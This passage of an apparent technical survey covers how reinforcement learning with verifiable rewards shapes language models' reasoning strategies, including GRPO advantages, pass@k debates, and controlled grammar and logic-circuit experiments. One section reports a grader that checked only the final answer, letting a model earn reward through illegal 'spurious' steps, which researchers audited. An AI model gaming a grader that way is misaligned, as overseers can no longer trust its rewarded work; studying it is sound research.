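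When a success earns 1 and a failure 0, the advantages in a group of G attempts depend only on the number of successes, m. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) derives an advantage of √((G − m)/m) for each success and −√(m/(G − m)) for each failure. For a group of 16, the values are as follows.

| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
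|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

GRPO gives a lone success almost four times the weight of a success in an evenly split group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to problems that nearly all rollouts pass or nearly all fail. GRPO therefore responds strongly to a rare success once one occurs.

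If all 16 rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) An attempt that went wrong in its last line gets the same reward as gibberish. Other parts of the objective, such as a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model, may still change the parameters, but they carry no information about how to solve the problem. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) keeps only rollouts with nonzero advantage and waits until it has a full batch of them. This avoids empty updates, but the model still gets no reward signal from problems where every attempt fails.

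### How often a solution turns up

Suppose a solution takes four familiar choices, and the model gets each one right half the time. A rollout then succeeds with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, and a group of 16 contains at least one success with probability

1 − 0.9375¹⁶ ≈ 64%.

In DELTA, Sun and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts for each of 48 problems at every training step. At these odds, about 31 of the 48 problems would have at least one successful rollout from the first step.

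Suppose the solution depends on one step that the model takes once in a million rollouts, and the rest is certain. At 768 rollouts per training step, it takes about 1,300 training steps to average one success. The chance of seeing none in that time is still 37%, and a 95% chance of at least one takes about 3,900 training steps. DELTA's run on bouncing balls lasted 300. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a much larger run, with 512 rollouts at each of 10,400 training steps, or 5.3 million in total. That would produce about five successes on average, but only if every problem in the run required the same rare step.

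One success wouldn't be enough either. GRPO limits how far a batch can move the model, and a common setting stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once the token is 20% more probable than before. If the rare step were a single token and one success raised its probability by that much, the next success would still take about 1,100 training steps on average.

These odds are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones for problems like OMEGA's quintic, which is solved by a substitution. They also describe training on the problem itself, but the models in OMEGA and DELTA never trained on their test problems. Their test results depend on which probabilities change when they train on the practice problems.

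If a problem requires two skills and a link between them, and the model gets each of the three right 30% of the time, it solves 0.3³, or about 3%, of such problems. Training on the skills separately might raise each of them to 90%, and the model would then solve 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 24%. This is close to what Yuan and colleagues' model scored on pairs of string functions after training on single ones. The calculation also suggests why rewarding pairs worked so well. At 24%, nearly every group of 16 attempts contains a success, so training can strengthen the link right away.

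Practice may improve the algebra or arithmetic needed for a transformative problem, but the old method solves the practice problems, so training does little to encourage a different one. The probability of the new step stays the same, or falls if practice shifts probability toward the old method.

### Twenty easy choices or one hard one

However, a long combination of familiar steps can be as hard to find by chance as a single strange idea, so rarity alone doesn't distinguish the two. If a model has to make twenty choices and has even odds of getting each one right, it gets them all right with probability 0.5²⁰, which is also about one in a million.

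The difference is that practice on easier problems can prepare the model for a harder one, so it never has to solve the harder one by luck. If practice on problems with four choices raises the model's accuracy on each choice from 50% to 90%, it will get all the choices right in a twenty-choice problem 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the time, and a group of 16 attempts will contain a success with probability 87%.

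A rare single step gets this kind of help only if some easier problem rewards the same step and makes it more likely. OMEGA's quintic has such a relative:

x³ + 6x − 2 = 0.

This cubic has no rational root either, and the same substitution, x = t − 2/t, reduces it to t³ − 8/t³ = 2, which gives the root 4^(1/3) − 2^(1/3). Algebra textbooks teach this method for cubics, so a language model is probably far more likely to try it here than on the quintic. After some rewarded practice on cubics, the model might need only a modest extension of a familiar trick to solve the quintic. But if every practice problem can be solved by testing rational roots, the model is never rewarded for using the substitution.

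Rewarding partial steps can have the same effect within one problem. Suppose the one-in-a-million step consists of three parts that must come in order, each with a 1% chance. If only the complete sequence earns a reward, the expected wait is still 1,300 training steps. If each part earns some credit, about 8 of the 768 rollouts in the first training step already contain the first part. Once training has raised that part's chance to 50%, about 4 rollouts per training step also contain the second. When the first two parts are both at 50%, about 2 rollouts per training step contain all three, so each part appears often enough to be reinforced without a long wait.

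Partial credit requires a grader that can recognise the parts of a solution. A program that checks only the root of a quintic equation can't credit a wrong solution for a promising substitution. On DELTA's factory puzzles, partial credit helped the model start learning one family but failed on a harder one.

### When the next level is too far away

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, proved a version of this for a very small transformer. Each problem gives a starting state and L instructions, which the network has to apply in the right order. It can already carry out any single instruction, so it only has to learn which one comes next. It gets a reward only if the final state is correct.

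The learning signal from problems of length L turns out to be roughly proportional to

Δᴸ(1 − Δ),

where Δ is the probability of the correct next state minus the probability of an unrelated one. The first factor is close to the chance of getting every step right. The second shrinks as the model runs out of mistakes to correct. The table gives the value of the expression for three lengths.

| Δ | Length 5 | Length 15 | Length 45 |
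|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.008 |

(The table uses the same Δ for every length. In the real network it is lower on long problems, because attention is spread over more instructions, so their true position is worse.)

At first, only the short problems provide a usable signal. Learning from them raises Δ, which makes the longer problems learnable. Huang and colleagues proved that a mixture of lengths produces steady progress when each length is only a few times the one before. With larger gaps, the model has to become almost perfect at one length before the next gives any useful signal, so performance stays flat for a long time and then jumps. Supervised training on every intermediate state avoids this problem because the network gets feedback on each step, whether or not it reaches the end.

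The same pattern appeared when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to multiply whole numbers. Training only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers brought accuracy above 90% within 100 steps, but training only on five-digit numbers left it at zero for all 1,000 steps. When the training set mixed every length from three to nine digits, the model learned each length soon after the one a digit shorter. When the mixture contained only three-, six- and nine-digit numbers, progress stalled after the first length, and accuracy on nine-digit numbers stayed at zero.

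A larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, learned from five-digit and even six-digit problems alone, so whether a problem is "too far away" to learn from depends on the model as well as the task. Multiplying longer numbers is exploratory generalisation, since the method stays the same. Huang and colleagues vary only the number of steps, and say that their analysis doesn't cover planning or search. Their theory explains how a model can learn longer and longer combinations from reward, but it doesn't include the case where the model lacks an idea it needs.

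### Staircases and leaps

A branch of supervised learning theory comes closer to one. Here each input is a list of d random signs, +1 or −1, and the correct answer depends on only a few of them. The network has to find out which. Two examples, with z₁ to z₄ as the signs that matter, are

f = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

g = z₁z₂z₃z₄.

f and g depend on the same four signs, but g is much harder to learn. Someone who knows three of the signs still has only a 50% chance of guessing g, so no smaller set of signs gives any clue. f is higher on average when z₁ is +1, so the network can pick out z₁ first. The term z₁z₂ then makes z₂ easier to find, and so on up to z₄. *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) named this structure and proved that networks can learn such functions efficiently by combining simple features into more complex ones.

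Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned the idea into a measure called leap complexity. When a function's terms are added one at a time, the biggest jump is the largest number of new variables that any single term brings in. The biggest jump depends on the order of the terms, and the leap is its smallest value over all possible orderings.

They conjecture that the number of training steps grows roughly as d^(leap − 1), or as d when the leap is 1. The last column below gives this estimate for 100 inputs, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

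| Function | New variables per term | Leap | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 100 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2, 2 | 2 | 100 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 3 | 3 | 10,000 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 4 | 1,000,000 |

All four functions contain the same final term, but they differ in how much of it the earlier terms prepare the network to learn. Adding the single term z₁z₂ to g cuts the estimated training time from a million steps to a hundred. Without that term, the initial signal is weak. The network's first updates correlate with the right variables at a strength of about d^(−3/2), which is 0.001 when d is 100. Separating a signal that weak from noise takes on the order of 1/0.001², or a million, examples.

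In one experiment, a network learned a function that depended on 14 of its 100 inputs. After the first variable, it had to find the rest in leaps of 4, 4 and 5. Its error stayed level for long periods and dropped suddenly whenever it found the next group.

The general rule remains a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs, a restricted class of functions and a modified training procedure. The rule also assumes a fresh example at every step. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) showed that using the same batch of examples just twice lets a network start learning many functions that aren't staircases, which disproved a related conjecture from the 2023 paper. Certain symmetric functions remain hard to learn even when batches are reused. By the paper's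 criterion, g is one of them, because reversing any two of its signs leaves the answer unchanged.

These results apply to language models' strategies only by analogy. The theorems concern small networks that start from random parameters and learn from correct answers, while a language model starts with many methods and learns from its own attempts. We also don't know what the "variables" of a strategy would be, so we can't compute the leap from listing cases to subtracting exceptions. Still, the analogy gives a reason to expect that how hard a new solution is to learn depends less on its total length than on the largest part that no easier part prepares the model for. Huang and colleagues' multiplication results fit that expectation, but they don't test it on new strategies.

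### What the odds leave out

The probability of a strategy depends on which solutions count as using it. If a model gave each token of a routine 500-token solution a 90% chance, it would write that exact text only about once in 10²³ attempts. The probability becomes meaningful only when it covers all the texts that use the same method. Someone has to decide which texts those are, and a broader definition gives the strategy a higher probability. For the word-counting problem in OMEGA, "subtract the exceptions" might include both a solution that states 3ⁿ − 3 at once and one that reaches it after noticing the pattern in small cases.

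A score of zero doesn't show how rare a strategy is, which matters for training. At a success rate of 1%, each training step of 768 rollouts would contain about eight successes, so reward could reinforce the strategy from the start. At one in a million, a success would appear about once every 1,300 steps, leaving almost nothing to reinforce. Ruling out all rates above one in a million with 95% confidence would take about three million failed attempts.

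The arithmetic also leaves out that a model with a long chain of thought can work towards an idea gradually. The probability of each token depends on everything before it, so a substitution that is extremely unlikely in the first line may become much more likely after the model has tried every rational root and noticed that the equation has only odd powers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that training with reward alone, without worked solutions, made a model check its work and explore alternative approaches within a single response. A model that has learned to drop a failing method and look for another has in effect a general skill that makes many strategies more likely. The small models in OMEGA and DELTA may have had less of this skill.

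Finally, an unfamiliar strategy may be a long combination of familiar steps, since a solver could build even the quintic's substitution from standard moves in algebra. On this view, compositional and transformative generalisation lie on one continuum, ordered by how likely the model is to sample the solution. The model already samples some solutions often. It almost never samples others but could reach them through easier problems or partial successes, and its training offers no such route to the rest. The quintic could lie almost anywhere on this continuum, depending on what else the model has practised.

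## Whether reinforcement learning adds strategies the base model lacked

Reinforcement learning strengthens solutions that a model already samples, so it can seem unable to add new ones. Researchers have argued about this since April 2025, partly because they mean different things when they say that a base model lacked a strategy. They may mean that the model had no chance of producing the strategy, that the chance was too small to matter in practice, or that the model had only the parts and training combined them. These claims can overlap, because a strategy made of familiar parts may also be very rare before training, but each needs different evidence.

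### The base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models before and after RLVR by giving them many attempts at the same problems. The models had up to 32 billion parameters, and most came from the Qwen2.5 family. The tests covered programming, questions about images, and six mathematics benchmarks that ranged from school exercises to competition problems.

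To estimate pass@k, the researchers sampled n attempts at each problem, counted the correct ones, c, and averaged this quantity over all the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. Putting c/n into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ would give results that are too low on average. With one correct attempt out of 1,024, pass@1 is 0.1%, pass@128 is 12.5% and pass@1024 is 100%. When k equals n, a problem solved once gets the same score as a problem solved a thousand times. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a given fraction of its attempts, such as 20% or 80%.

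In most of the tests n was 128, 256 or 1,024. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B performed as Yue's group trained it with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

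| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The losses at k = 256 are modest and don't occur in every test. On MATH500, another mathematics benchmark, six reinforcement learning algorithms all scored slightly above the base model at k = 256 (96.4–97.4% against 96.2%). The more consistent result is that large gains at k = 1 came with almost no gain at k = 256.

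Results on individual problems are similar. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's scores, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. On the school exercises there were 25 such problems for the base model, and 24 of them had at least one solution with correct reasoning. At least one published example of correct reasoning contains arithmetic errors. The problem gives the number of residents of a town who own each of four things, and how many own exactly two or exactly three, and asks how many own all four. The base model found the right strategy and set up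 the right equation, but it added the ownership totals to 1,924 instead of 2,024, and added 437 and 468 to 805 instead of 905. The two errors happened to cancel, which gave the correct answer, 73.

A comparison with distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, suggests that the test can detect new abilities added by training even when k is large. A seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model across the whole range of k.

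On ordinary mathematics and programming benchmarks, the base models could find most of the correct solutions within a few hundred attempts. Pretraining gives a model the most practice in these subjects, so the result is weaker evidence about problems where the base model starts with almost no relevant skill. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

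### What the support argument proves

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect a limit. It defines a model's support on a problem as the set of correct solutions to which the model gives a probability above zero. It then proves that RLVR can never add a solution to the support, because a solution with probability zero never appears in a rollout, so it never earns a reward and its probability stays at zero after every update.

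Wu and colleagues acknowledge that language models don't meet the theorem's main condition. The network's last step, a function called softmax, gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite text has some chance of appearing. The base model's support therefore contains every correct solution, and the theorem rules nothing out. A corollary states that as k grows without limit, the trained model's pass@k cannot end up above the base model's, but with softmax both approach 100%.

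The proof also assumes that an update cannot raise the probability of a solution the model didn't sample. But all of a network's solutions depend on the same parameters, so learning from one changes the probabilities of others. Yuan and colleagues' string model, for example, got better at combinations it had never practised. Even a probability of exactly zero can rise during training. Some training runs let a model sample only from its five most probable tokens, so the sixth has zero probability. If attempts that use the fifth token keep failing, training lowers that token's probability, and the sixth can enter the top five.

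For solutions that are very rare but not impossible, Wu and colleagues prove a second limit. Without any added exploration, one update can raise the probability of such a solution to at most

e^β · (τ + √(2δ)),

where τ is the cut-off for "very rare", such as 1 in 10,000, and β, which is never negative, sets how strongly the update favours reward. The last quantity, δ, limits how far the model had already moved from the base model, measured by KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. Once δ reaches 0.5 the expression is greater than 1, so it no longer limits anything. Over a 500-token solution, an average divergence of 0.001 per token is enough to get there. The limit therefore applies only to models that training has barely changed.

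A more useful result describes an idealised version of training, in which the model reaches a target reward while staying as close as possible to the base model q. The probability of each solution y is then proportional to

q(y) · e^(β·R(y)),

where R(y) is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Every correct solution gains by the same factor. If the base model is right 1% of the time and e^β is 100, the new model is right about 50% of the time. But if one correct solution in a thousand used an unusual method before, one in a thousand still does. Idealised training makes a model more reliable without changing its mix of successful methods.

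In a revised version of the paper, Wu and colleagues prove that this idealised training cannot lower pass@k for any k. The losses that Yue and colleagues measured must therefore come from ways real training differs from the ideal, such as learning from a limited number of samples or letting practice on one problem change the answers to another.

None of this shows whether any actual model had zero chance of producing a strategy. No finite number of failed attempts could prove that it did, so the useful disputes are about how rare a strategy was and where it came from.

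### Rare solutions and long training

Liu, Diao and colleagues gave an early reply to the sceptics in *ProRL* (May 2025). They argued that earlier studies had relied on subjects such as mathematics, where the base model may already have had so much training that reinforcement learning stalls early. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for unusually long, and changed GRPO to keep the model's attempts varied. They reported large gains on tasks where the base model had done poorly, even when the models were allowed many attempts at each problem. Many of these tasks came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that programs generate and check.

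Wu and colleagues, two of whom (Ximing Lu and Yejin Choi) had also worked on ProRL, tested the same model. The base model often failed to write its answers in the expected format, which could have exaggerated ProRL's advantage, so they improved the prompts and how their program extracted the answers. The table gives their results for one attempt and for the largest number of attempts they tried.

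| Puzzle | Base, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Most attempts | Base | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a graph with 20 vertices | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Moving boxes | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Counting animals' legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

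On graph colouring, the trained model could usually do in one attempt what the base model needed thousands of attempts to do, so whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts one allows. Moving boxes is better evidence that training added an ability, because the trained model's lead grew from about 7 points to 15 and had not closed after 16,384 attempts. On the last two puzzles, however, the trained model lost some of what the base model could do.

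Losses were also more common than gains on ordinary benchmarks. On six mathematics benchmarks, with 8,192 attempts per problem, both models solved 1,349 problems, the base model alone solved 59, and the trained model alone solved 3. On five benchmarks in other subjects, with 2,048 attempts per problem, the base model alone solved 76 problems and the trained model alone solved 23.

Some of these apparent gains and losses are only luck, because a model can easily miss a problem that it rarely solves. Luck can't plausibly explain 59 losses against 3 gains, but it could explain the revised paper's result for a 14-billion-parameter model from the Phi-4 family, which gained 16 problems and lost 23 out of nearly 3,000. The heavy losses in mathematics may therefore be particular to ProRL's model or training.

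Cai and colleagues suggest a practical test for expansion: whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model fails even with the same large number of attempts. By that standard, ProRL shows some expansion, mostly outside mathematics. Sun and colleagues report a larger gain in DELTA, where training that began by giving partial credit raised a model's score from 0% to 100% on one family of factory puzzles.

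### What an average can hide

Yuan and colleagues objected to how the sceptics measured ability. A benchmark usually mixes easy and hard problems, so a model can gain a new skill without raising its average score. Suppose a base model eventually solves 90 of 100 problems and never solves the other ten. If training teaches the model to solve two of the ten but makes it lose three of the 90, its score falls from 90% to 89%, even though it can now solve two problems it couldn't solve before. Yuan's group calls this the "reranking illusion", because the average makes it look as if training only changed the order in which the model tries its existing solutions.

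Their string functions let them measure each level of difficulty separately. On problems with one or two functions, which the base model could often solve, the trained model's lead shrank as k grew, as the sceptics had found. On problems with five nested functions, its lead grew from 4 points at k = 1 to about 25 points at k = 1,024.

The objection makes Yue and colleagues' benchmark curves weaker evidence that training never adds a skill. It doesn't fully rebut their case, because they also compared results on individual AIME problems, without averaging, and found no gains.

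The trained model's lead over the base model can grow across the range of attempts that researchers can practically test even if training only made a rare solution more common, so Yuan and colleagues go too far in calling the growing lead clear evidence of a new skill. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training raises this to once in 250, the lead is only 0.4 percentage points with one attempt but about 89 points with 1,024 (98% against 10%). With 100,000 attempts, both models almost always succeed and the lead disappears. The change in the model's errors, from ignoring the composition to slips in single functions, is better evidence that its method changed.

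*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found curves that cross in the opposite direction to Yue's. On one category of tasks, agents that could retrieve information while they worked scored 33.5% with a single attempt after reinforcement learning, compared with 36.3% for the base agents. The trained agents matched the base agents at about four attempts and were 4 points ahead at 64. This suggests that training made them less reliable but able to solve a slightly wider range of problems. The difference is small, and 64 attempts are too few to rule out that the base agents would catch up with more.

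### A model with a known past

All these comparisons start from models whose pretraining data nobody can fully inspect. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided that problem by training a small transformer from scratch on data they generated.

The data come from a grammar with 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one, two or three different strings of two to six letters, and no string belongs to more than one letter. Replacing a string with its letter is a contraction. One of their grammars includes these rules:

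a → qs, q → nd, s → iq.

To contract "ndiq" to a single letter, one can replace "nd" with "q" to get "qiq", then "iq" with "s" to get "qs", and finally "qs" with "a". The pretraining data contained long chains of random expansions and contractions, in which each step applied exactly one rule. The chains were not directed toward a goal, and none contained a shortcut.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model to contract a word to the letter from which they had built it, writing out every step in at most 256 tokens. The usual solution fits within this limit at level 1, is one step too long at level 2, two steps too long at level 3, and so on up to level 5. This training used only levels 1 to 3, with 60% of the problems at level 1.

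A program checked the format and the final letter, but not whether the steps were legal, so the model could earn a reward by finding a valid shortcut or by breaking the rules. To tell these apart, Abdulsalam and colleagues checked the text before and after each rewrite against the grammar and sorted the rewrites into four categories. The examples below use the three rules above.

| Category | Example | Reason |
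|---|---|---|
| Primitive | iq → s | Applies one rule |
| Macro | qiq → a | Combines iq → s and then qs → a |
| Parallel | ndiq → qs | Applies nd → q and iq → s at once |
| Spurious | iq → a | No series of contractions gives this result |

This audit answers a question that pass@k cannot, which is what the model did to reach a correct answer.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 10 of 16 problems at level 1 with 1,024 attempts at each. It solved three at level 2, one at level 3, and none at levels 4 and 5. Afterwards, it could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 with only 16 attempts, although it had never trained at those levels. It had previously failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 problems there, so its average success rate had been below about 1 in 11,000 (at 95% confidence).

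In the audit, the model's successful solutions at first consisted mainly of primitive contractions, which it learned to apply more reliably. Macros became more common from about the 5,000th training iteration and outnumbered primitive contractions by about the 12,500th. Parallel contractions increased later. The model kept finding new macros throughout training, but by the end most of those it used were shortcuts it had found earlier and could apply to new problems.

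### Why copying successes was not enough

Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) on the same problems improved the model faster than reinforcement learning at first but then levelled off, and the gap between the two methods was largest at the hardest levels. RFT produced many steps that went beyond the primitive rules, so a lack of experimentation doesn't explain why it fell behind. Most of those steps were spurious, whereas reinforcement learning rarely produced spurious steps.

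Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by considering any feature that a solution may have, such as a particular shortcut. Suppose n of the G rollouts for a problem succeed, and the feature appears in k⁺ successes and k⁻ failures. GRPO then tends to make the feature more common if

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

is positive, and less common if it is negative. In a group of four rollouts with two successes, an illegal step might appear in one success and both failures. The expression is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages the step. RFT discards the failures, keeps the success that contains the illegal step, and trains the model to copy it.

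This could also explain why RFT did so badly on Yuan and colleagues' string functions. But the derivation leaves out several parts of GRPO, so it doesn't prove that learning from failures caused the difference in results. The paper also shows that, with unlimited samples and very small updates, both methods would change the model in the same direction, which fits RFT's strong start.

### What pretraining had to supply

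Abdulsalam and colleagues controlled the pretraining data, so they could also test what the base model needed by varying how strongly the data favoured contractions. When a word allows three expansions and one contraction, an even choice gives the contraction a 1 in 4 chance. The usual setting gave contractions four times the weight of expansions, which raises this chance to 4 in 7 and makes several contractions in a row more likely.

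After pretraining with an even choice, the model never reliably adopted macros or parallel contractions during reinforcement learning. With higher weights, they appeared earlier and more often. As a control, the researchers pretrained a model with the same total share of contractions as the double-weight model, but with fewer in a row. It did about as badly as the even-choice model. Frequent practice at individual contractions was therefore not enough, and the model also needed to practise them in sequence.

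This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can assemble a method from known parts. The pretraining data contained no macros, the audit identified the rules that each macro combined, and breaking up the sequences in pretraining largely prevented macros from emerging. It also shows why describing a strategy as "already in the base model" is too vague. The base model had the rules and tended to chain them, but it almost never produced a complete solution to the hardest problems.

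It is harder to say whether a macro is a new strategy. The task resembles OMEGA's transformative problems in that writing out every step becomes unworkable at the higher levels. But the shortened solution follows the same route with some lines left out, whereas the substitution that solves OMEGA's quintic is a different method from testing rational roots. The training was also more helpful than OMEGA's, because levels 2 and 3 rewarded shortcuts directly and level 1 gave the model problems it could already solve. OMEGA's model practised only problems for which the old method worked.

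### From letters to logic circuits

The small transformer might have memorised useful strings, so Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B. The model had to simplify logic circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through gates such as "and" and "or". Meaningless symbols stood for the gates so the model couldn't easily use what it knew about logic from pretraining. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to teach it what each gate did and how to remove one gate at a time, but this training included none of the shortcuts they later analysed.

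The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solution fit within a 128-token limit. It rarely solved those with longer step-by-step solutions, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of the four levels that required shortcuts. All of these solutions contained at least one valid shortcut, and none relied on an illegal step.

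The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising strings. The table lists the shortcuts the researchers looked for, using ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not", and ⊕ for "exactly one of the two is true".

| Shortcut | Needed during reinforcement learning? | Correct uses, out of the circuits where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
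| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

In all of the first three, the part in brackets is a constant that the solver can remove, because Y ⊕ Y is always false and Y ⊕ ¬Y is always true. The model had practised this idea in two forms and usually applied it in a third.

The last shortcut, absorption, needs a different idea because nothing in the expression is constant. If X is true, the expression is true, and if X is false, both sides of the "or" are false, so Y makes no difference. The model never used absorption, although Qwen3-4B had very probably met the rule in ordinary notation during pretraining. Eleven circuits are a small test, and training had never required this shortcut, so the result doesn't show that reward couldn't teach it. But it matches the pattern in OMEGA, since what the model learned from reward carried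 over to a close relative of the practised shortcuts but not to one that works for a different reason.

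## How practice with one method crowds out others

A model may fail to use the method a problem needs because it almost never produces that method. It may also keep choosing the method it has practised even though it can produce the better one. Reinforcement learning can strengthen or correct this habit, depending largely on whether more than one method earns reward on the practice problems.

### Forward and backward reasoning

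Krishnamurthy and colleagues studied this choice with their arithmetic problems, which use remainders after division by 11. For the steps "add 3, then multiply by 4", an evaluation problem gives the starting number, 5, and requires finding the result, 10. An inversion problem gives the result and requires finding the starting number. Forward reasoning applies the steps in order, while backward reasoning undoes them from last to first. Either method can solve either type of problem.

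| Method | Evaluation: start at 5, find the result | Inversion: the result is 10, find the start |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 5 + 3 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32, which leaves 10 | Call the start x. Then 4(x + 3) = 4x + 1 = 10, so 4x = 9 and x = 5 |
| Backward | Call the result x. Undoing the steps gives 3x − 3 = 5, so 3x = 8 and x = 10 | 10 × 3 = 30, which leaves 8, and 8 − 3 = 5 |

(Multiplying by 3 undoes multiplying by 4, because 3 × 4 = 12 leaves 1.)

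Forward reasoning suits evaluation and backward reasoning suits inversion, because in each case the solver only has to keep a running total. A solver who swaps the methods has to set up and solve an equation.

The researchers fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems of both types with two to five steps. One was trained only on forward solutions, one only on backward solutions, and one on a mixture, with the method for each problem picked at random. All three then solved about 80% of new problems of the same length, but for different reasons. The forward model solved nearly every evaluation problem and 60–65% of inversion problems, while the backward model solved nearly every inversion problem and 55–60% of evaluation problems. The mixed model selected its method at random, so it used the awkward one about half the time.

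Next came reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps. The table gives accuracy on problems of that length before and after.

| Methods taught | Inversion, before | Inversion, after | Evaluation, before | Evaluation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 11% | 11% | 97% | 99% |
| Backward only | 39% | 96% | 12% | 12% |
| Both | 27% | 94% | 64% | 97% |

The models with one method mastered the type of problem that suited it but made no progress on the other type, where they did barely better than guessing (9%). The mixed model reached about 96% overall. Within roughly 40 training steps, it learned to work forwards on evaluation problems and backwards on inversion problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection and distinguish it from strategy improvement, getting better at carrying out a method.

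They consider selection the main cause of the mixed model's gains. The table supports this for evaluation problems, where using forward reasoning every time would have reached 97%. But the backward model solved only 39% of long inversion problems before reinforcement learning, so perfect selection alone would have raised the mixed model from 27% to about 39%. Most of the rise to 94% must have come from carrying out the method better. This reading is supported by another run, in which reinforcement learning used only problems with two to five steps. The mixed model's accuracy rose to 92% on long evaluation problems but reached only 32% on long inversion problems.

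Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge in any run, whereas Abdulsalam and colleagues' models developed shortcuts. Yet during pretraining, Qwen2.5 had very probably seen equations solved by undoing operations. Twenty passes through 2,048 forward solutions may have made the forward model so unlikely to use that method that reward could not bring it back.

### How a method that works can disappear

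Reward can also drive out a method that works. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, and on the practice problems one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 60%. If each round of training reproduced the methods in proportion to their successes, the more reliable method's share would be 60% after one round and 98% after ten. The less reliable method would nearly vanish, even though it usually worked, and it might be the only one that works on a later problem. (OMEGA's matrix-rank decline may be a case of this.)

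Researchers usually track this narrowing through entropy. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, 0.33 when the split is 90–10, and 0 when one token is certain. In one training run logged in *What Broke & Why*, a search agent's average entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a steep early decline in every run that lacked a countermeasure. Across 11 open models, Cui and colleagues report that entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, while the models made 76% of their eventual gains. They fitted test performance R to entropy with the formula

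R = −a·e^H + b,

where a and b are constants estimated from the data. When H reaches 0, R equals b − a, so the formula predicts a ceiling on performance. Constants estimated from the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

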